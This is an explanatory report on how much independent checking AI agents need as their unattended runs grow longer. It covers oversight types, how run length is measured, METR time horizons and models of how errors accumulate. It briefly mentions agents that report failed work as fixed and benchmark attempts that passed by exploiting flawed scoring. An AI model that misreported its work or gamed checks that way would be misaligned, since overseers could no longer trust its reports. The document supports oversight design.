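# Matching verification effort to how long an AI agent runs unattended

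## What unattended agents do and what it means to verify their work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools, such as running code or editing records. Agents now work for hours or days without a person looking at each step, so someone has to decide how much checking their work needs, when it happens and who does it. The decision may be made by the developer who builds the agent, the deployer who puts it to work in an organisation, or a regulator who writes rules for both.

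### Agents, actions and unattended runs

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, takes in the result and adjusts the plan until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. The user supplies a goal and the agent works out the steps, which is why Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe users as delegating discretion as well as work.

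Agents have no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying them. Most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. The acting matters most for checking. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber-security agencies use it to distinguish agents, which connect to other software and can act without human intervention, from generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use.

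An action is one tool call or other step an agent takes, such as opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. Some actions only read and others write. A misreading does no damage until the agent acts on it, but it may cause an error that appears fifty actions later.

An unattended run is a stretch of agent work during which no person or independent system reviews what the agent has done. A run can be unattended even if the responsible person is nearby, as long as they aren't checking the work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, uses two related terms: "horizon" for the number of steps a task requires, and "episode" for one complete attempt at it. One episode can contain several unattended runs if someone checks the work along the way, and one unattended run can include many small tasks. A task's horizon depends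 largely on the task itself, but the deployer chooses how long the agent goes without review.

Suppose a company's supplier records are full of duplicates, outdated addresses and old bank details. One evening the staff leave an agent to correct them, and when they return 10 hours later it has taken 2,000 actions. If nobody checks its work before morning, those 2,000 actions are a single unattended run.

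### Why reviewing every action stops being practical

For short tasks, a person can approve each step that matters. For example, a user of Anthropic's products can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. This gets harder as the number of actions grows. The supplier agent acts once every 18 seconds on average. A reviewer who needed one minute per action would take more than 33 hours to review one night's work, and an agent that had to wait for each decision would be no faster than its reviewer.

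Even a minute per action may be too low an estimate, because a reviewer often has to understand the surrounding steps to understand one step. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names, and a reviewer would have had to read a 7,230-word log to audit how they got there.

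Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Official and semi-official guidance now accepts this. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people cannot approve each action once chains of actions become long and complex. So the deployer has to choose which actions or results people will review, and when.

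### Four kinds of oversight

The usual term for human supervision, "human in the loop", obscures that choice. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the human might approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor activity, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident, and that each role has different information and a different workload. For deciding how much to check, the useful distinction is whether the check happens before, during or after the action.

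A person can approve an action before the agent takes it. The agent shows what it proposes to do and waits. Of the four kinds, this is the one that can reliably stop an irreversible action. IMDA recommends it for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others the user wants to add. In one of its case studies, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking by default but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lapses at the end of the session. Approval can also cover a whole plan. In the Plan Mode of Anthropic's coding agent, the user reviews and edits the plan once, before the agent acts. This saves many prompts, but Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a low-level step.

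Approval also covers only the action about to be taken. A person who approves action 401 may learn nothing about the previous 400, so an agent can ask for permission all night and still leave most of its work unreviewed.

Watching a run live means following the agent's actions as they happen, with the power to interrupt. The watcher can discover an error within seconds, but is busy for as long as the agent is and has to interpret a situation that is still changing. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. A program can also do the watching. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to call a tool.

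Checking at intervals means examining what the agent has done since the last check and correcting any errors before they spread further. The check interval is the set number of actions, or the set time, between checks. Lists of oversight methods often don't include interval checking as a separate category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) divides oversight into retrospective, real-time and continuous. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, lists control beforehand, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after the fact. However, Casper and colleagues include "batch review", and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, provides for continuous, scheduled or event-triggered monitoring. Interval checking deserves its own heading because someone has to choose the check interval.

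Auditing after a run means reconstructing what the agent did from its results and logs. The agent never has to wait, and the auditor can take as long as the work needs. Passi and Singh describe a case from a computational biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The final figures fell within tolerance, so a quick check of the output would have passed the work. When the researchers went through the agent's procedure, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average.

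An audit comes too late to stop an agent from building on its mistakes. Some actions also can't be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives emails to third parties and financial transactions as examples, and argues that oversight after the fact is not enough on its own where their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last two kinds are not sharply distinct, because an audit at the end of a run is an interval check whose interval is the whole run.

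### What counts as a check, and what makes it independent

A check is any examination of an agent's actions or results that can find an error and lead to its correction. Passi and Singh count "steering", by which they mean configuring and instructing the agent before it starts, among the main oversight practices, but steering is not a check. For example, denying the supplier agent any access to the payment system makes some errors impossible, but it involves no examination, so it cannot find the errors that remain possible. A log that no one reads is not a check either. Unlike human oversight, checks include examinations carried out by a program.

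Verifying an agent's work means checking more than the final result. Zhu and Cai describe safe delegation as a chain in which each link can break. The agent must interpret the request correctly, the requester must have the authority to make it, the rules must permit each action under current conditions, the outside system must respond as the agent assumed, and someone or something must observe the final state and its side effects. The agent's own explanation doesn't verify any of these links. The supplier agent, for example, might understand its instructions, write a correct address, fail to notice that the database rejected the change, and still report the record as fixed.

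Checks on an agent's work therefore need to be independent: made by a person, program or organisation other than the agent, whose mistakes are not expected to coincide with the agent's own. The idea is older than AI agents. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1998), written for the operation of the department's facilities, defines independent verification as a separate qualified person checking that an operation or the position of a component meets established criteria. The department's online glossary entry, *Independent Verification*, adds that the verifier must not have taken part in the work or observed it. The guide uses the term "concurrent dual verification" when a second person observes the operation.

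Observers are probably excluded because a person who watches a colleague open what both believe to be the right valve has already accepted the belief that needs testing, unlike someone who arrives later with only the criteria and the valve. A person who follows an agent's reasoning step by step and finds each step plausible is in the same position as the observer.

A checker can easily be separate from an AI agent without being independent of it. Suppose the supplier agent merges the records of two companies with similar names. A second copy of the same model is a separate checker, but if it looks at the same records, it is quite likely to find the merger reasonable. Zhu and Cai warn of correlated error when the acting model is the only judge of its own work. A person who reads only the agent's summary is also separate but depends entirely on the agent's account. Comparing the merged record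 with the official company register is a much more independent check, because the register's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends as much on the evidence a checker uses as on who the checker is.

### The trade-off and its quantities

Each check takes money and the reviewer's time, and the agent may also sit idle until the review is finished. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, its ability to work autonomously. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that review quality can fall when approval requests become too frequent. To avoid some of the idle time, *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding back only the actions that depend on the one under review, so that the agent can continue with the rest.

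Each unchecked stretch also has a drawback, because the agent can build on errors that no one has caught. Passi and Singh describe one such hazard in the fly laboratory. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graphs look plausible, but every later step uses labels attached to the wrong moment.

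Weighing the two costs against each other takes five quantities. The figures for the supplier agent are all invented.

- The duration is the length of the run in actions or in time, here 2,000 actions over 10 hours.
- The error rate is the probability that a single action introduces a harmful error, here 0.0005, or one in 2,000.
- The cost of delay is the further damage that an error does while it goes unnoticed, here $0.80 with every later action.
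- The cost of a check is what the deployer pays each time someone or something examines the work, here $40.
- The detection rate is the probability that a check finds an error that is there, which the example leaves open because it depends on the checker.

The constant $0.80 is a simplification of how a wrong merger spreads. The agent copies the wrong bank details into one record after another, leaving staff with more to undo.

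With these figures, both extremes look bad. A separate check after every action would cost $80,000 a night, while even an error in the first action could do only about $1,600 of damage by morning. With no check until morning, an error at action 500 can affect 1,500 later actions and costs $1,200 by the time anyone finds it. The cheapest interval lies somewhere between one action and 2,000, and a deployer can calculate it after replacing the invented numbers with estimates.

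## Measuring how long an agent runs unattended

The duration of a run is the easiest of the five quantities to observe, but different ways of measuring it give very different answers. The supplier agent ran for 10 hours by the clock and took 2,000 actions. The company could also estimate how long a clerk would need to make the same corrections, say 50 hours, or a minute and a half per action.

### Clock time, actions and human working time

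Clock time since the last check is the simplest measure to collect, but it depends on how fast the model runs and how many steps it takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise it in stages.

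In the table below, the supplier agent does the same night's work in other ways.

| Change | Clock time | Actions | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2,000 | 50 hours |
| The model runs twice as fast | 5 hours | 2,000 | 50 hours |
| Four agents share the records | 2.5 hours | 2,000 (500 each) | 50 hours |
| The agent writes scripts that do ten actions' work at once | 1 hour | 200 | 50 hours |

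If the company checks the work every five hours, each check covers 1,000 of the original agent's actions. Once the model runs twice as fast, keeping that schedule doubles the check interval to 2,000 actions, even though no one decided to change it. Four agents at the original speed take 4,000 actions in the same five hours if they have enough records to keep them busy.

The number of actions is the best measure for calculating how errors build up and how often to check, because the supplier agent's error rate and the damage from an unnoticed error are both expressed per action. This measure works only while actions stay about the same size. An agent that starts writing scripts takes a tenth as many actions, but one bad script can spoil ten records, so the deployer has to estimate the error rate and the damage again.

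Clock time matters when outside events happen on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent. If the company pays its suppliers at 6 a.m., wrong bank details have to be found before then, however few actions the agent has taken since the mistake. Managers also need clock time to decide when reviewers should be on duty.

Human working time is the only column with the same value in every row of the table, which makes it useful for comparing agents that differ in speed and style. It also gives a rough idea of how much work is waiting for review. But no log contains it, so the company would have to estimate it by timing a clerk on a sample of records and scaling up.

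### How long agents run in practice

The best public data on clock time come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The study measured how long each turn lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

Most turns are short. Anthropic found a median of around 45 seconds, which had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from the holidays with more tightly defined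 work.

The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. A deployer who tracked only the median run over those months would have missed the rise, so it helps to track the longest runs as well.

Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models shorten turns, and so do sub-agents, which a main agent launches to work on parts of a task in parallel. Harder tasks lengthen turns. The data contain only the net result.

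Turn duration is an even weaker proxy for the length of an unattended run, because a turn can end without anyone examining the work. In Anthropic's sample of the reasons Claude stops itself, 12% were requests for missing credentials or access. A user can respond by pasting in a password and leaving, which ends the turn but not the unattended run. Conversely, a user may watch a 40-minute turn from beginning to end.

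The study also covers Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could not measure duration there because it cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions. Instead it had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, since Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The measured share was 87% for the simplest goals and 67% for complex ones. None of these percentages can be converted into a duration, because even when a person is involved, the agent may have made hundreds of calls since anyone last looked at its work.

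Claude Code later added "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) examines each action and blocks those that look harmful, so the user no longer has to approve every command. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that auto mode is now the default and that, across all Claude Code use, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Vorwerck gives the ratio without the underlying minutes. Multiplying the earlier study's 45-second median by nine would not supply them, because that study counted interruptions differently and the mix of users has changed since.

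Vorwerck's interviews show more clearly what the long runs look like. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary. One agent that Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. When four sessions run during an hour away from the desk, they add up to four agent-hours of work.

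Whether those seven hours were unattended depends on the kind of error. The classifier is a separate program that examines every action, so for dangerous commands the agent was never unattended. But it doesn't assess the quality of the work. A similar classifier for the supplier agent could block an attempt to delete the database and still let the agent merge the records of two companies with similar names, because the staff asked it to merge records. A deployer should therefore state which errors a check can find before counting it as the end of an unattended run.

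### METR's time horizon, step by step

The best-known figure for how long AI agents can work is METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time. The current public method uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of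 the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. The lengths probably overstate how long the tasks would take someone who already knows the project, because the people METR hires start with as little background as a new employee.

Next, each agent attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

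METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The formula in a note that METR published in March 2026 can be rearranged as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The other two numbers belong to the agent, and METR chooses the values that best match its successes and failures. One is h, the time horizon, and the other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

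When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so it reflects how gradually the agent's probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Deployers who need 99% reliability have to test for it on their own work.

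### Why a time horizon is not a running time

METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in human time, and not how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes a human 12 hours, or it might fail in 20 minutes.

The supplier agent's night of work would take a clerk 50 hours, but METR would not call it a 50-hour task. By METR's reasoning, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. The supplier records can be split up in the same way, so a model with a half-hour horizon might be able to make each correction and could carry on all night. Using a model with a 50-hour horizon would not make the run safe to leave unattended.

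A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A deployer who gives an agent the same kind of job every night is therefore likely to see it work nearly always or hardly ever, and will learn more from a few supervised trials than from the published horizon.

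Anthropic's study compares METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, since the first measures task difficulty and the second measures elapsed time, but thinks that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle. These two numbers are not enough to support that conclusion. An agent several times faster than a person could finish a task that takes a person five hours in about an hour, so much of the apparent gap may come from comparing human time with agent time.

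### The newest values

Through early 2026, models improved faster than METR could add long tasks. The January 2026 version of METR's task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

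METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The estimated rate of improvement depends on the period and the tasks. METR first estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, METR used the January suite to calculate a doubling every 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase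 in a year.

The update also included tests of work that needs judgment, where the results were much weaker. Newsroom America describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential trend is therefore best established for work whose success a program can confirm. This makes checks harder to plan, because agents are less dependable on work that needs judgment, and a low-effort automatic check is usually unavailable for it.

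### How far to trust the numbers

Several 2026 reanalyses agree that the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because averaging only the successful times makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

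In its March note, METR tried alternative curves and found that reasonable choices could cut the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found it close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person longer is hardly any more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute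 the exponential growth, and their estimates predict success on unseen tasks better than METR's method does. But they see no reason to expect the same relationship for longer tasks, which is a reason for caution about horizons that rest on newly added long tasks.

For a deployer, the most important objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September with an OpenAI figure that works out to about 12 minutes.

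Naam's ratios are less certain than they look. The long horizons are conversions from a different index of model ability, not METR's own measurements, and companies' internal work may include tasks that no one could complete as stated, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a deployer who read a safe run length off the published chart would be wrong by a factor of three or four. The horizon is still useful for judging roughly whether the hardest single piece of a job is far below the limit of what the model can do or close to it.

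### What to log

A company can't learn from these published figures how long its own agent went without a check. The model's provider often can't tell either, since it may have difficulty linking API requests, as Anthropic does, so the company has to keep the records itself.

One approach is to use the logs that agents already produce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* works from Claude Code's telemetry and defines a turn as a sequence of consecutive command-line interactions bounded by human input. That is easy to compute, but for unattended duration the boundary has to be a check, and human input often isn't one. A log that can separate the two needs at least the following:

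- for each action, the time, the agent that took it, the tool it used and any records it changed
- for each agent, the agent that started it and a job number that stays the same through restarts
- for each check, the time, the checker, the actions it covered, the evidence the checker looked at and the errors it found

An unattended run consists of all the actions under one job number that no check has yet covered. Its length is the number of those actions or, in clock time, the age of the oldest one. Checking a random sample can cover a whole batch, but with a lower detection rate than checking every action.

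The most common mistake is probably to count an unread approval as a check. Suppose the supplier agent asks permission to merge two records at action 1,200 of 2,000, and an employee taps "approve" on a phone two seconds later without examining anything. This is still one run of 2,000 actions, but if the approval is logged as a review, the log will show two runs, one of 1,200 actions and one of 800.

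Restarts cause a similar error. If the agent crashes after 1,000 actions and a script restarts it under a new session number, a dashboard that counts by session will show two five-hour runs. The wrong bank details from the first session are still in the database and the agent is still copying them, so only a check should reset the count.

Sub-agents are easy to overlook because their work may not appear in the main agent's log. If the supplier agent hands the records to four sub-agents and coordinates them overnight, it might take 40 actions itself while they take 1,960. A company that counted only the main agent's actions would think it had a short run to check and miss 98% of the actions.

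## Estimating how errors build up during a run

To judge the risk in a long run, a deployer needs to know how often actions go wrong and whether that rate changes during the run. The simplest assumption, that every action carries the same small risk, gives a useful first estimate, but with real agents the risk varies from action to action.

### A constant error rate

Let e be the error rate and n the number of actions in a run. Each action is clean with probability 1 − e. If e never changes and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all n actions are clean is

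(1 − e)^n

and the expected number of errors is n × e.

The supplier agent has an error rate of 0.0005, so a night of 2,000 actions has one expected error. The chance of a night with no errors is 0.9995^2,000, or about 37%. Another 37% of nights have exactly one error, and the other 26% have two or more.

| Actions | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 78% |
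| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 14% |

Doubling the length of a run doubles the expected number of errors and squares the chance of finishing without any. Which figure matters more depends on the job. Supplier records are mostly separate, so one wrong merge leaves nearly all the night's other work intact, and the company cares about the number of errors. In a software project where each step depends on the last, a single uncorrected error can ruin the result, so the chance of an error-free run matters more. That chance falls quickly, and the supplier agent could take only 20 actions, about six minutes of work, before it dropped below 99%.

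### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's tests. METR measures the length of a task in human working time, so Ord assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Success then declines with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

p = (1/2)^(t / h)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

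Ord proposes that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents rarely recover from their mistakes, and an agent that has worked for an hour is just as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first.

Comparing measured horizons at different success rates tests the model. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, three stretches with 80% success each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

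### Comparing the prediction with METR's figures

METR publishes both horizons, and the 80% horizon is consistently shorter than Ord's model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (as first listed) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

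Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model METR had tested when Ord wrote, and Ord considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already gave 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The ratios for newer models are further from 0.32.

According to the news site Aigazine, METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The table's corrected 80% value comes from METR's statement that adjusting for noise raises it by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

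If the failure rate were constant, the 50% and 80% horizons would give the same rate. But if the company estimated the supplier agent's error rate from the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, counting each action as a minute and a half of human work, the 50% horizon would give about 3 expected errors a night and the 80% horizon nearly 10.

Some of the discrepancy may come from the fitting method. METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on tasks that should be easy. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. That brings the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above 0.22, still well short of 0.32.

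### Why mixed difficulty looks like a falling failure rate

One explanation for the short 80% horizons is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard survival-analysis tool that lets the failure rate change over time. Its shape parameter is 1 for a constant rate and below 1 for a falling one. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

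However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. Its failure rate on each task is constant, with a half-life of 100 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. Its overall 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. Hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the attempts that last longest are nearly all on easy tasks, and the overall failure rate falls even though the rate on each task stays the same.

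At five hours, this invented agent succeeds at 97% of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. That resembles METR's finding that GPT-5 always passed about a third of tasks of similar length and always failed another third. Ord had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of rising ones. Repeating each task provides the missing information. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, succeeding twice in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. The task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. That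 length would be less than half the horizon if the failure rate falls during a run, and more than half if it rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. When Zhao compared runs started at different times, the intervals for the five strongest models in METR's older dataset all lay on the rising side. Results from the newer dataset are less clear. Three of five models had intervals on the rising side, but none of ten did in a separate analysis of all pairs of runs that included only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes things the data cannot confirm, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Even a rising rate might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time.

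So a deployer shouldn't assume that an agent that has worked well for six hours is safer in the seventh. The choice of statistical model matters even more for work that needs high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain because two curves that fit the data about equally well can give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

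### What experiments on long tasks have found

Experiments that deliberately lengthen tasks give mixed support for a constant error rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curve shapes using 10,664 runs. A geometric decline, which a constant error rate produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly.

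Sharp drops in success were much more common in HORIZON, a benchmark built by inserting extra steps into tasks or joining several tasks together. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In every domain, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites and much later in operating-system and database work.

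The drop may be that sharp partly because the benchmark measures length in subtasks, and one more subtask can add several actions or a harder kind of action. But a deployer can't rule out a sudden drop by extrapolating from short runs, because a model may perform almost perfectly right up to it.

The kind of work also matters a lot. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested 10 open models on 396 tasks, split evenly among software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two setups, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The scores below give partial credit for finished subtasks, so they are not success rates.

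| Work | Under 5 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

A likely reason for the flat result in document processing is that human time is a poor guide to how many actions the agent takes. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25, so the agent has fewer chances to go wrong in the document task.

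Khanal and colleagues' results mostly don't support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. To predict a model's success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, they raise its success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than this prediction, and two did worse.

Knowing where in a run errors enter also helps in planning checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median origin was 18% of the way through, and the fault typically became visible only after another 67% of the run. In the supplier agent's overnight run, that would mean an error at action 360 and a visible symptom at about action 1,700.

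The early origins of these failures don't show that agents make fewer errors later in a run. The study looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, which favours early positions. Even if errors occurred at a constant rate, averaging four per run, the first would fall at a median of about 17% of the way through. Most of the runs were short, often around 10 steps, and no human did a second reading to check the AI's labels. The study did compare those labels with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs.

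Average rates can also hide rare disasters. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business in which each decision is simple but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The best models made money in most runs, but Wang, Wen and colleagues recount that every model had some runs that derailed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. An agent like this might average one error a night by having nine clean nights and one with ten errors. Its chance of a clean night would be 90%, not the 37% given by the constant-rate model, but its bad night would be far worse than that model suggests.

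### Why errors can become likelier later in a run

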